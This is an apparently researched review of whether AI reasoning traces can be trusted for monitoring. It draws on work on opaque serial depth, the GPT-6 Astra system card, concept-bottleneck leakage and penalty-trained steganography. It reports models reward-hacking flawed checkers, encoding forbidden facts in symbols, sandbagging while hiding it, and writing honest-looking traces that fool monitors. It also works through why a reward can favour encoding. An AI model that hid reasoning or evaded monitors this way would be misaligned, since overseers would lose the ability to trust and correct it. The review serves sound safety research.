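Their evidence includes a result about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process inside the network retrieves a rough result for numbers of about that size while another performs the addition, but the model described a different procedure when asked how it had found the answer. This shows models can misreport their own computations. However, the model was describing a sum it had already done without writing any steps, so the result has little bearing on traces that a model writes before it answers.

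Traces may deserve more trust than this. When a researcher changes 340 to 350 and the model still answers 408, the test counts the trace as unfaithful, but a careful person who found a wrong number in their own notes would correct it too. The model could pass only by repeating a mistake that someone else inserted. The test is also artificial, since the model would not have written 350 itself, and we can't assume that it treats its own traces the same way.

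A trace can also leave something out without giving a false account. People rarely list everything that affected a decision, and they could not name some of the influences on them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues, makes a related claim in its subtitle, that a trace "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Even a bypassed trace can be accurate. If one internal computation produces both the answer and a correct written account of how the model reached it, altering the account won't change the answer, but a reader can still learn from the account.

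How much the omissions matter depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A student learning how to solve the problem loses little if the trace doesn't mention that a friend suggested 418. A monitor often wants the kind of fact that these experiments found missing, such as whether a program was written to pass its tests by a shortcut, or whether an applicant's nationality affected a loan decision. The results on hints are strong evidence that something can influence an answer without appearing in the trace, but much weaker evidence that the model didn't use the steps it wrote.

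### Problems too long for a single pass

A model could at least attempt most of the questions in these experiments without writing out its reasoning. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, note that written reasoning helps most on mathematics and symbolic problems and much less elsewhere. They attribute part of the difference to repetition. In their simplified model of learning from worked examples, an example with many steps is especially informative when every step applies the same rule, but this advantage can vanish when each step applies a different one.

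Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model should have to use its written reasoning to solve a problem with enough dependent steps. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack can perform, the model must therefore put some of its working in the text.

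*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how many steps a network can compute in a row without passing through anything readable, such as a written token. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations along the longest path with nothing readable on it. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs and one to add their sums.

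Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple threshold function, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

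The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the same method gives a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text, or 4,490 at the maximum length. The limit for the version with 27 billion parameters is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large.

By the same formula, doubling the length of the prompt allows the small model only 8 more steps before it has to produce a token. But each token it writes starts another pass that can build on the last, so a 1,000-token trace allows a chain of steps up to about a thousand times as long as a single pass does.

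These figures are upper limits on what a network could do in one pass. We can't infer from them how many steps a real task needs, and a problem that people solve in many steps may have a much shorter solution. Complexity theory offers some reassurance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, certain problems, including a standard form of planning, have no shallow circuit. But such results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so we can't use them to show that a particular act of sabotage takes too many steps to plan without writing.

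Text can also help without containing any reasoning. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn to solve problems using filler tokens, such as a long row of identical dots. The dots are the same for every problem, so they can't carry an intermediate result. They give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but hardly any more sequential steps. Models don't normally benefit from dots and needed special training to do so. The argument about long chains of dependent steps therefore still holds. But filler tokens complicate the truncation test, because a model that does worse with a shorter trace may have lost computation as well as information. Replacing the missing text with an equal number of dots would separate the two effects.

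### What counts as readable

The necessity argument shows that intermediate results go through the tokens, but not what the tokens mean. It would apply equally to a model that wrote its working in a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest two separate reasons to call a token readable. The first is that a reader might be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, which experimenters can test. The second is that training might have optimised the text mainly to imitate human writing, in which case its words should keep their usual meanings. They add that the second reason becomes weaker as other training incentives grow.

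Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adopt a permissive version of the second reason. They count a token as readable if three conditions hold:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand.
- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as raw internal values.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its words as a stand-in for some other kind of data.

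Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a token, even if the training makes the trace illegible in practice. Developers can therefore calculate the measure from the model's design alone, before training begins. It also means that the measure limits how much a model can compute around its text but doesn't limit an encoded side channel within the text.

By this measure, Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years, roughly in line with their number of layers. Other designs could change this quickly. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one token to the next, an unreadable path can run the whole length of the text, so depth grows with T rather than with the logarithm of T. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that feeds its internal state back in place of written tokens.

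GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made this a practical concern because it uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until the reasoning became completely opaque.

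### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's test results suggest that depth is only part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using measurements by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The first row of the table gives the length of competition mathematics problem, in human working time, that each model solves half the time when it has to answer without a trace.

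| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Problem length without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the trace obeyed, traces of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the trace obeyed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

AISI cautions that the 30.9 minutes may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training data, but that error would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. If the chief scientist's figure is right, it is also hard to attribute a more than eightfold increase to depth. More likely, Astra makes better use of the steps available in each pass, which a limit on the number of steps doesn't measure. The necessity argument still holds for Astra, but it now applies only to harder problems.

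OpenAI also tested how well a monitor can judge the model's behaviour from the trace. In some tests, the researchers planted information in the prompt, as in the hint experiments, and asked the monitor whether that information affected the answer. In others, they asked which steps the model took, or whether its output had some property, such as cheating on a programming task. At most trace lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra's traces than with Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence and are more often empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length.

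The gap did not close in two other tests. In one, the researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent justification, much as GPT-3.5's explanations had in 2023. Astra's final answers were sometimes more informative than its trace. Oddly, they cited the added opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read the final answers did better with Astra, the newer model.

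### Control over the trace

The other rows of the table measure whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model that lacks this control would presumably also struggle to keep incriminating remarks out of its trace, so developers find low scores reassuring. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, followed the instructions in only 1.7% of traces of the length OpenAI compared.

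Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, investigated why control is often so low. Two of the open models they tested, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, gave "Okay" a probability above 99% as the first word of a trace. When an instruction ruled out this opening, the probability was still above 98%. The instruction raised the probability of acceptable openings, but their total stayed below 0.25%. It had therefore affected the models' predictions even though their text showed no sign of it. When a trace did begin as requested, the models could often continue that way. Part of the apparent inability was a habit of starting with the same word, which is a less secure safeguard than a real inability would be.

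Van Deventer and colleagues also found that, across twelve models, those that were good at adding things to a trace or changing its style tended to be worse at leaving things out. The first skill mostly went with traces that were easier to monitor, and the second often with traces that were harder to monitor. The pattern is tentative because the study covered only twelve models and only two of the tasks involved leaving things out, but it suggests that a single score for control can mislead. The distinction gives little reassurance about Astra, whose control rose on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

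In one example in the system card, OpenAI asked Astra a historical trivia question and told it to think about something else in its trace. Astra wrote a few lines about a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a fact takes no written steps, so Astra could write about anything and still answer, and the description of the desk need not have contained a hidden message. OpenAI found that control over the trace and the ability to work without one rose together, but it had not established why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them.

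Greater control matters if a model uses it to avoid oversight. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to give wrong answers deliberately and avoid detection. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its trace, and the monitor missed more. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every case in that test. These results come from models following instructions or from artificial settings, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

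OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning in seemingly unrelated text. It infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The no-trace results make this less reassuring, because those tasks can now include a competition problem that takes a person half an hour.

The main evidence on hidden reasoning comes from a test in which models had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing unrelated programming work. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need to write out its reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its traces and actions always detected the mathematics. The monitor was told what kind of reasoning to look for, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. Concealing an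 entire calculation is also harder than hiding a few bits of extra information in the wording of an ordinary trace. The test would not have detected those few bits, which would be closer to concept leakage.

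## What do the leakage results predict for text trained under reward?

Experiments on concept bottleneck models suggest when training might lead a model to put a few bits of extra information into the wording of its trace. In those experiments, leakage occurred or grew under three conditions: the bottleneck could vary without changing its intended meaning, the task needed information that the named concepts didn't cover, and the reader could use the extra information. These conditions are an inference from several studies, mostly on images or artificial data, and no single study sets them out together.

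### The three conditions

The first condition is freedom to vary without changing the meaning. A soft score can vary in its exact value, and text can vary in its wording.

Havasi and colleagues give a way to measure the second condition. Their completeness score is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain:

completeness = I(Y; c) / I(Y; c, x)

The completeness score is 1 if the photograph x adds nothing to the concepts c, and 0 if the concepts are useless for the task. It was 0 in the experiment with odd and even digits, where every image had the same true concepts. In the experiment with three hidden numbers, the first two concepts determine the answer only half the time. They provide 0.5 bits about a 1-bit answer, so completeness is 0.5 if the input fully determines the answer.

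Leaked information is valuable when a model's concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with varying numbers of concepts. Models whose training limits leakage, such as independent models, lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. He attributes missing concepts to the cost of labels and the difficulty of foreseeing every concept a future task will need.

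Language can name almost anything, so a gap in a reasoning trace is more likely to come from training that discourages the model from writing something down than from a lack of words for it. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) points out that training usually rewards correct answers but may penalise some of the steps that lead to them for making the text too long or not matching what the user expects.

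The third condition is easy to meet unless the reader trains only on true concept values. A simple lookup was enough in Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, and Havasi and colleagues note that a flexible reader such as a deep network can learn these patterns quickly.

Extra information can affect the answer only if the bottleneck has room to carry it and the reader can use it. Training favors adding such information when the intended concepts aren't enough for the task, but some leakage occurs even when they are, as when concept layers retained facts that were irrelevant to the task.

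### Five predictions

Joint training minimises L_Y + λ·L_C. Reward training can take a similar form, maximising R − μ·P, where R is the reward for the answer, P is a penalty on the trace and μ is the penalty's weight. P might count forbidden words or depend on a monitor's verdict.

L_C compares each score with the concept's true value, which pulls the score towards the concept it is named after. P has no true values to compare against, and it falls when the trace stops showing something unwanted, whether or not the remaining words mean what they appear to mean.

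The table gives five predictions for text and a result that would count against each.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training writer and reader together leaks more than training them apart | A writer and reader that never learned from each other show as large a steganographic gap |
| Forbidding content that the task needs pushes it into other wording | Accuracy stays at the level the permitted content supports, even though the model sometimes encoded the rest before training |
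| More freedom of wording allows more leakage | Traces in a rigid format leak as much as free prose that states the same facts |
| Penalties on surface features don't remove leakage | After such a penalty, careful rewording no longer lowers accuracy, although the answer still depends on the trace |
| An accurate or readable surface is no evidence that nothing else is carried | Among similarly trained models, those with more readable traces consistently leak less |

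The first prediction follows the usual ranking of training methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) ranks independent training best at keeping concepts close to their human meaning, with sequential training in between and joint training last. A comparison by Margeloiu and colleagues on the bird photographs fits this ranking. They measured how closely the importance of each concept in a model matched its importance in a reader that uses the true concept values. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. These figures are weak evidence because they come from saliency maps. The prediction concerns only the amount of leakage, since the digit experiment showed leakage even under sequential training.

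*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) offers a possible counterexample from reinforcement learning. It compares joint and sequential concept bottlenecks in agents that learn to cook together in a simulated kitchen. Both versions ended with similar rewards, which the researchers took as reassurance that the joint version was not gaining reward by "hacking" its concept estimates. This is weak evidence against leakage. A sequential reader can also use leaked information, so both versions might have leaked. If the named concepts already held everything the task required, leaked information would not have increased the reward.

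The second prediction extends the missing-concept experiment, in which information about an unnamed concept passed through the scores for the other two. Penalizing certain content in a trace would create a similar gap, but only if the model needs the trace to carry that content. If the model can work out the content from the prompt in a single pass, it can use it without writing it down. The prediction is therefore strongest for content that takes many steps to derive, or that the model sees only while it writes the trace.

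Experiments with meaningless concepts support the third prediction. Mahinpei and colleagues measured leakage as the advantage of soft scores over hard ones, and this advantage grew with the number of concepts. However, Makonnen and colleagues found generally higher leakage estimates with 50 concepts than with 200 in their artificial data. They suggest that a narrow bottleneck may increase the potential for leakage and also make it harder to estimate. No model had learned to leak in that data, so the result doesn't show how training would respond to a narrower bottleneck.

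Adding a named concept to a real model gives the writer another number to vary, but it may also supply missing information that the task needs. A fair test on text would therefore keep the permitted facts the same and vary only how freely the model can phrase them.

The main precedent for the fourth prediction is concept whitening, which left a leak even in a model that passed the purity tests. Almudévar and colleagues state what a penalty would have to achieve instead. With Z for a concept's representation, X for the input and C for the concept's true value, the condition is

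I(Z; X | C) = 0

This means that once we know the true concept C, the representation carries no further information about the input. For text, we would replace C with the surface meaning M, and the condition would be that the wording carries no information about the prompt beyond M. Neither a count of forbidden words nor a monitor's disapproval measures any such extra information. A surface penalty could still reduce leakage by accident if it made the useful wording rare and the model found no substitute. But the developer could not tell from the total reward whether this had happened.

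The fifth prediction is that a readable trace can still carry hidden information. A test of concept accuracy shows that a score contains its concept, and a test of readability shows that a trace has a clear surface meaning, but neither checks for additional information. Models can also mislead people who read them correctly at face value. In the experiment with three hidden numbers, the answer depended equally on all three, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a reader trained on the leaky scores appeared to give the first number more importance than it had. An unreadable trace doesn't necessarily carry hidden information, because it may just be badly written.

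### A reward that favours encoding

Suppose a model has to answer yes-or-no questions that depend on one intermediate fact. It is right 90% of the time if it can use the fact and 50% of the time if it can't. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the model states the fact in its trace. The model can't work out the fact while answering, so it has to read the fact from the trace.

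| What the trace does with the fact | Average reward for the answer | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it plainly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Leaves it out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Encodes it in other wording | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Encoding earns the most. Without the penalty, plain reasoning would also earn 0.9, and training would have no reason to prefer the code.

The best option in the table is not necessarily the one that training finds. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model actually writes. If the model encodes the fact once in a million attempts, the probability that it never does so in 100,000 attempts is

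(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The run would therefore have about a 90% chance of never producing an example to reward. It would take about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one, and 3 million for a 95% chance. One success might still not change the model much. Leaving the fact out is easier to learn, and it raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.5. The model would therefore probably learn to omit the fact and guess, even though encoding it would earn a higher reward.

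This calculation assumes that a complete code has to appear at once. A partial code might be much easier to find. Suppose two phrasings are equally common, and the answer happens to be right 52% of the time when the phrasing matches the fact under some pairing of the two, and 50% of the time otherwise. With 5,000 attempts of each kind, the difference would be about twice its standard error, so 10,000 attempts could already contain a usable signal. Training could strengthen the association, which would make it easier to detect and reinforce further.

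So whether a partial code increases reward matters more than how rare a finished one is. Roger and Greenblatt make the general point that a model might learn to encode its reasoning if it can "explore" its way into doing so. They compare this with AlphaGo, which went beyond its human examples of Go by learning from its own games. But every game of Go has a clear result, whereas a slight association between wording and success could easily get lost among the other things that affect a model's reward.

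### Why text may leak less

A concept score can leak information through arbitrarily small shifts, which gradient descent can use. In the example with cats and dogs, suppose the writer raises one of the "fur" and "tail" scores from 0.95 by a small amount d and lowers the other by d, then does the reverse for the other animal. The concept error rises by only about 1.1d², because the terms proportional to d cancel. If the reader responds at all to the difference between the scores, one of the two ways of assigning these shifts to the animals lowers the reader's error roughly in proportion to d.

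When the shift d is small enough, a gain proportional to d is larger than a penalty proportional to d². Some leakage therefore gives a net gain however large the penalty weight λ is, though a larger λ makes the best shift smaller. The training algorithm can calculate the useful direction from the reader's error and follow it from the first step.

Ordinary reward training has no such route through the text, because the model either writes a word or doesn't. The algorithm has to sample whole attempts and compare their rewards. Havasi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they gave a model some extra yes-or-no concepts, z, without labels. They used a method called REINFORCE, which samples values for z and adjusts the writer according to how well the reader then does:

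∇E[p(y | c, z)] = E[p(y | c, z) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the writer's weights. The change makes sampled values more likely if the reader gives the correct answer y a high probability after seeing them. Havasi and colleagues say this works well when there are only a few sampled concepts, so sampling alone doesn't prevent a writer from learning to pass on unnamed information. But a trace of 1,000 tokens involves a thousand consecutive choices, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped.

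A second reason for caution about the comparison is that pretraining ties words to their ordinary meanings before reward training begins. Encoded reasoning is very rare in pretraining text, as Roger and Greenblatt note, so a model has little to imitate. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, who found that rewording the reasoning barely affected answers to mathematics and logic problems. If the models had relied on encoded steps, rewording should have made their answers worse. This is good evidence about the models of 2023, but it doesn't show how well words keep their ordinary meanings under much longer reward training.

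Encoding is also difficult. A bird classifier can leak information without extra work, but a model that hides a calculation in its text has to write coherent text, record an intermediate result in the wording, and use that result in the next step. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that hidden reasoning was much harder for models to learn than its component skills, though still possible. This difficulty gives less protection against the leakage of a single fact.

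### Why text may leak more

The reader in a concept bottleneck model has to learn what a separate writer's scores reveal. A reasoning model reads its own tokens with the same weights that wrote them, so it may already respond to regularities in its wording before reward training begins. In the cats and dogs example, the writer could not exploit the difference between the scores if the reader ignored it. A language model is unlikely to ignore differences in wording that way, because it learned in pretraining to predict text from small cues in what came before.

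Subliminal learning was strongest between copies of the same model, which suggests that shared weights make it easier to pick up patterns that other readers miss. But the student models needed further training, so those experiments don't show that a model can read a hidden fact from its own trace without it.

Reasoning models also lack concept models' most reliable protection against leakage, which is to train the reader only on true concept values. A trace has no such values, and any reward that changes how the model reads the trace can also change how it writes one. Unless developers use a second model to produce the answer, reward training on a reasoning model is always a form of joint training.

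## What has training done to the meaning of reasoning traces?

When training makes a monitor less accurate, the model may be bypassing its reasoning trace or using it as an encoded side channel. Telling these apart requires a second measurement, such as whether altering the trace changes the answer, or how well the model itself can predict its answer from the trace.

### Forbidden words

Training puts direct pressure on a trace when it penalises some of the trace's content. A developer might do this to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) had found that penalising mentions of a reward hack made the mentions disappear while the hacking continued.

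That result doesn't show whether the model no longer needed to write down the missing reasoning or kept it in the text in another form. Skaf and colleagues designed three tasks to look for the second possibility: multiplying two numbers, following a series of coin flips, and answering questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. In each, the reward combines a score for the answer with a penalty for any forbidden strings that a simple program finds in the trace. The model would normally use these strings to record information it needs.

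The coin task gives the clearest result. The prompt states which side of a coin is up at the start and then, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model has to name the final side, but the penalty covers the words for the two sides. In the successful run, the model replaced those words in its trace with arbitrary symbols and still answered correctly 98% of the time. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the trace for 320 problems, always using the same symbol for the first flip. Accuracy fell to 56% with one symbol and 55% with the other. When they began the trace the same way without the symbol, accuracy stayed at 98%.

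A planted symbol should be wrong in about half the problems, so a model that always followed it would score about 50%. The measured scores imply that when the symbol was wrong, the model followed it nearly nine times in ten, so it was using the symbols to keep track of the coin. This rules out a bypass.

Whether such text is hidden or only reworded depends on the reader. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor can't detect it and the model uses the specific tokens to solve the task. Their monitor only matches strings, so an ordinary synonym meets the first condition. In the multiplication task, they extended the list of forbidden strings twice, to about 70, and each time the model found another expression for multiplication. A person could still read those traces, so their surface meaning had not changed and they contained no encoded side channel.

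The coin symbols are harder to classify, but they are best described as an encoded side channel that a patient reader could decode. A single symbol means nothing by itself, but someone who knows the task could probably work out the code from a whole trace. In the earlier experiment with private codewords for coin flips, a reader without the codewords did better when it had more time.

The story task tests whether a model learns a separate substitution for each name or a general habit of substituting. Training penalized the use of characters' names, and the test stories included names that had not appeared in training. Plain names became rarer in both the training and test stories, and substitutes appeared in the test stories almost as soon as the penalties began. Accuracy dipped when the model nearly stopped using names, then recovered, which suggests the model needed the substitutes to tell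 the characters apart.

This evidence is weaker than the coin result because the researchers didn't plant false substitutes to see whether the answers followed them. They also judged by hand which traces contained a substitute. In some of the published sample traces, the model appears to have lost track of who the characters are. The results are therefore stronger evidence that avoiding names generalises than that the model can reliably read its own substitutes.

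The researchers also had to block easier ways to avoid the penalty. A model can avoid it by writing almost nothing, so they penalised very short traces in the first two tasks. In early work on the stories, where the reward was the sum of the two scores, the model produced random text without names and ignored the questions. Even with these precautions, the model found a code within six hours in only one of three runs on the coin task. It learned faster when the researchers inserted ready-made solutions, which made up as much as a tenth of each batch. This fits the expectation that a complete code is hard to find by sampling alone.

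### Reward for the answer alone

The coin model needed its trace to solve the task. A model that can cheat without writing anything down has less reason to develop a code. Anwar and colleagues, in their study of monitorability, trained models on three tasks that offer such a shortcut. One uses the Python exercises described earlier, where code can pass the two visible tests without solving the general problem. The others are as follows:

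- In BigMath, the model solves hard mathematics problems, but the program that checks its answers accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean4, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. It earns the reward if the Lean compiler accepts the translation, even if the translation says nothing of substance.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, and a model of similar size served as the monitor. It read the prompt and the trace but not the output, and judged whether the model was cheating. Anwar and colleagues compared four rewards:

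- The task reward depends only on the flawed check.
- The second setting adds a monitor reward, which is higher when the monitor sees no cheating.
- The third adds an oracle reward to both, which is positive when the monitor's verdict is correct. This requires knowing which outputs are really cheating.
- The fourth replaces the oracle reward with one for the information that the trace and output share, which requires no labels.

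The table gives averages from the end of training. "Solved" means that the output also passed the stricter check that the task reward ignores.

| Task and reward | Shared information (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, task only | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Python, with monitor | 0.004 | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Python, with monitor and oracle | 0.016 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 79.3% |
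| Python, with monitor and shared information | 0.030 | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| BigMath, task only | −0.116 | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BigMath, with monitor | −0.160 | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| BigMath, with monitor and oracle | −0.010 | 94.4% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| BigMath, with monitor and shared information | 0.069 | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean4, task only | 0.019 | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean4, with monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
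| Lean4, with monitor and oracle | 0.018 | 80.8% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Lean4, with monitor and shared information | 0.059 | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

The monitor failed on two of the three tasks even though the reward did not depend on the trace. For models trained with the task reward alone, it was right 31.9% of the time on BigMath and 16.0% on Lean4, compared with 90.2% and 78.7% for models trained with the stricter check as their reward.

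The monitor scored 92.5% on the Python exercises, but always answering "cheating" would have scored 95.7%, because that share of the programs cheated. The monitor was also instructed to count a trace as cheating if it didn't outline a detailed general solution, so it could catch a model that wrote very little without finding any evidence of a plan to cheat.

Adding the monitor reward made the monitor much less accurate. A monitor that approved every trace would have been right 28.0% of the time on Python, 3.1% on BigMath and 1.6% on Lean4. The actual monitor scored close to these figures, so it was approving nearly everything. On the Python exercises, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then returned to cheating once it had learned to write traces that the monitor accepted.

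On BigMath, the shared-information estimates and the traces both suggest that the model's plan to cheat bypassed the written reasoning rather than being encoded in it. The estimates count information in a private code in full, so if the model had moved its plan into coded wording, they could have stayed high while the monitor failed. But they were lowest in the two settings where the monitor failed. The traces read like genuine attempts with correct intermediate steps, after which the model gave an answer that exploited the flawed check.

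A negative estimate means that outputs were less probable after their own traces than they were, on average, across the model's traces for the same problem. We would expect this if a trace led towards one answer and the model then gave another.

The other two tasks support this explanation less clearly. Anwar and colleagues write that shared information fell further under monitor pressure in all three tasks, but their final figures show this only for BigMath. On Python, the estimate was close to zero with or without the monitor reward. That can happen simply because a model cheats almost every time, which leaves little variation in its outputs for the trace to predict.

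On Lean4, the estimated shared information was 0.019 nats for both the model trained with the task reward and the model trained with the stricter check, although the monitor was about five times as accurate on the second model. Low shared information therefore can't explain the monitor's failure there. A repeat of the Lean4 experiment with a different model, Gemma-4-12B-IT, is more consistent with that explanation. Under monitor pressure, its shared information fell from 0.027 to 0.003 nats during training, while monitor accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

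The tasks also made it easy to bypass written reasoning. Choosing a negative number takes no written reasoning, and the researchers told the model in the BigMath prompt that negative answers would earn more. For the Python exercises, they first trained the model on examples of cheating code without traces. The original model solved 68.4% of the exercises without a trace and 69.4% with one, so it hardly needed written reasoning. These tasks therefore provide little evidence for or against the prediction that a penalty pushes content the model needs into other wording.

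Pressure from a monitor doesn't always make a model evade it. In another BigMath experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a Llama model as the monitor and described the negative-number shortcut in its instructions. In two of three runs with the monitor reward, the trained model rarely cheated and the monitor was highly accurate. In the third, the trained model came to cheat on nearly all its answers and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

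### Legible traces that leave things out

Anwar and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4-mini to score the final models' traces from 0 to 4 on two qualities. Legibility is how well a typical person could follow the text. Coverage is how completely the text describes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 in every setting they scored, including those in which the monitor failed. Coverage varied much more:

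| Reward | Python | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| With monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| With monitor and shared information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

A trace can be easy to follow because it contains very little. The low coverage scores with the task reward suggest that the models had stopped writing out much of what led to their answers.

The monitor reward raised coverage on Python and BigMath even though monitor accuracy fell in both. This is probably because a detailed, honest-looking derivation tends to score well with the monitor and be rated complete by the judge, whether or not the model uses it. On the Python exercises, models trained with this reward also wrote the longest traces of any setting while learning to evade the monitor. A longer or more complete-looking trace therefore does not guarantee that the answer came from it.

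### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Rewarding information shared between the trace and the output made the monitor far more accurate in all three tasks, even though the model was still rewarded for satisfying the monitor. If the trace has to predict the output, a model that cheats has to reveal this in the trace and so loses the monitor reward. It can earn all the rewards by solving the problem honestly and explaining how. The shared-information reward worked nearly as well on Python and BigMath as the oracle reward, which needs labels. It worked less well on Lean4, where about a quarter of the outputs still cheated.

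Models trained with this reward solved fewer problems than those trained with the stricter check as their reward, for example 19.0% compared with 23.6% on BigMath. The strength of the reward also needed tuning for each model. Cheating returned when it was too weak, and when it was too strong, a 3-billion-parameter model often produced simple traces and outputs that didn't even cheat successfully.

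A model might also copy its output into the trace to earn the reward. On Lean4, 53% of the traces from models trained with this reward contained the complete output, compared with none from models trained with the stricter check. But deleting the copied passages barely changed monitor accuracy, which went from 51.2% to 51.6%. The copies usually appeared in the second half of the trace, and the model sometimes corrected them afterwards, so Anwar and colleagues reasonably interpret them as drafts.

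They then tested a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. In one prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimate and how to exploit it.

| Prompt | Shared information | Traces with at least two copies of the answer | Judged to be explicit gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
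| Told what the evaluator rewards | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Told how the estimate works | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the estimate. The last column supports this only if gaming is defined narrowly, because the judge looked for signs that the model was intentionally exploiting the grading. The share of traces with repeated answers rose from about one in 26 to more than half when the model knew what the evaluator rewarded, which is a large response to the incentive even if the traces rarely mention it.

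A monitor can read an answer that a model copies into its trace, but the model could also earn the reward by writing the answer in a private code. To test this risk, Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on simple equations that it needs a trace to solve. They rewarded it for giving the right answer while the monitor predicted a wrong one.

Without the reward for shared information, the monitor rejected almost every trace, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The model was mostly bypassing the trace. It had begun to compute some steps without writing them down, which it could not do reliably. Its traces shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100, and shared information fell.

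Five runs added the reward for shared information. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly every equation with a complete, readable trace. In three others, it partly succeeded at both solving the equations and misleading the monitor. In the remaining run, the monitor rejected nearly all the traces, even though they shared more information with the outputs than the traces in any other run. We would expect this combination from an encoded side channel.

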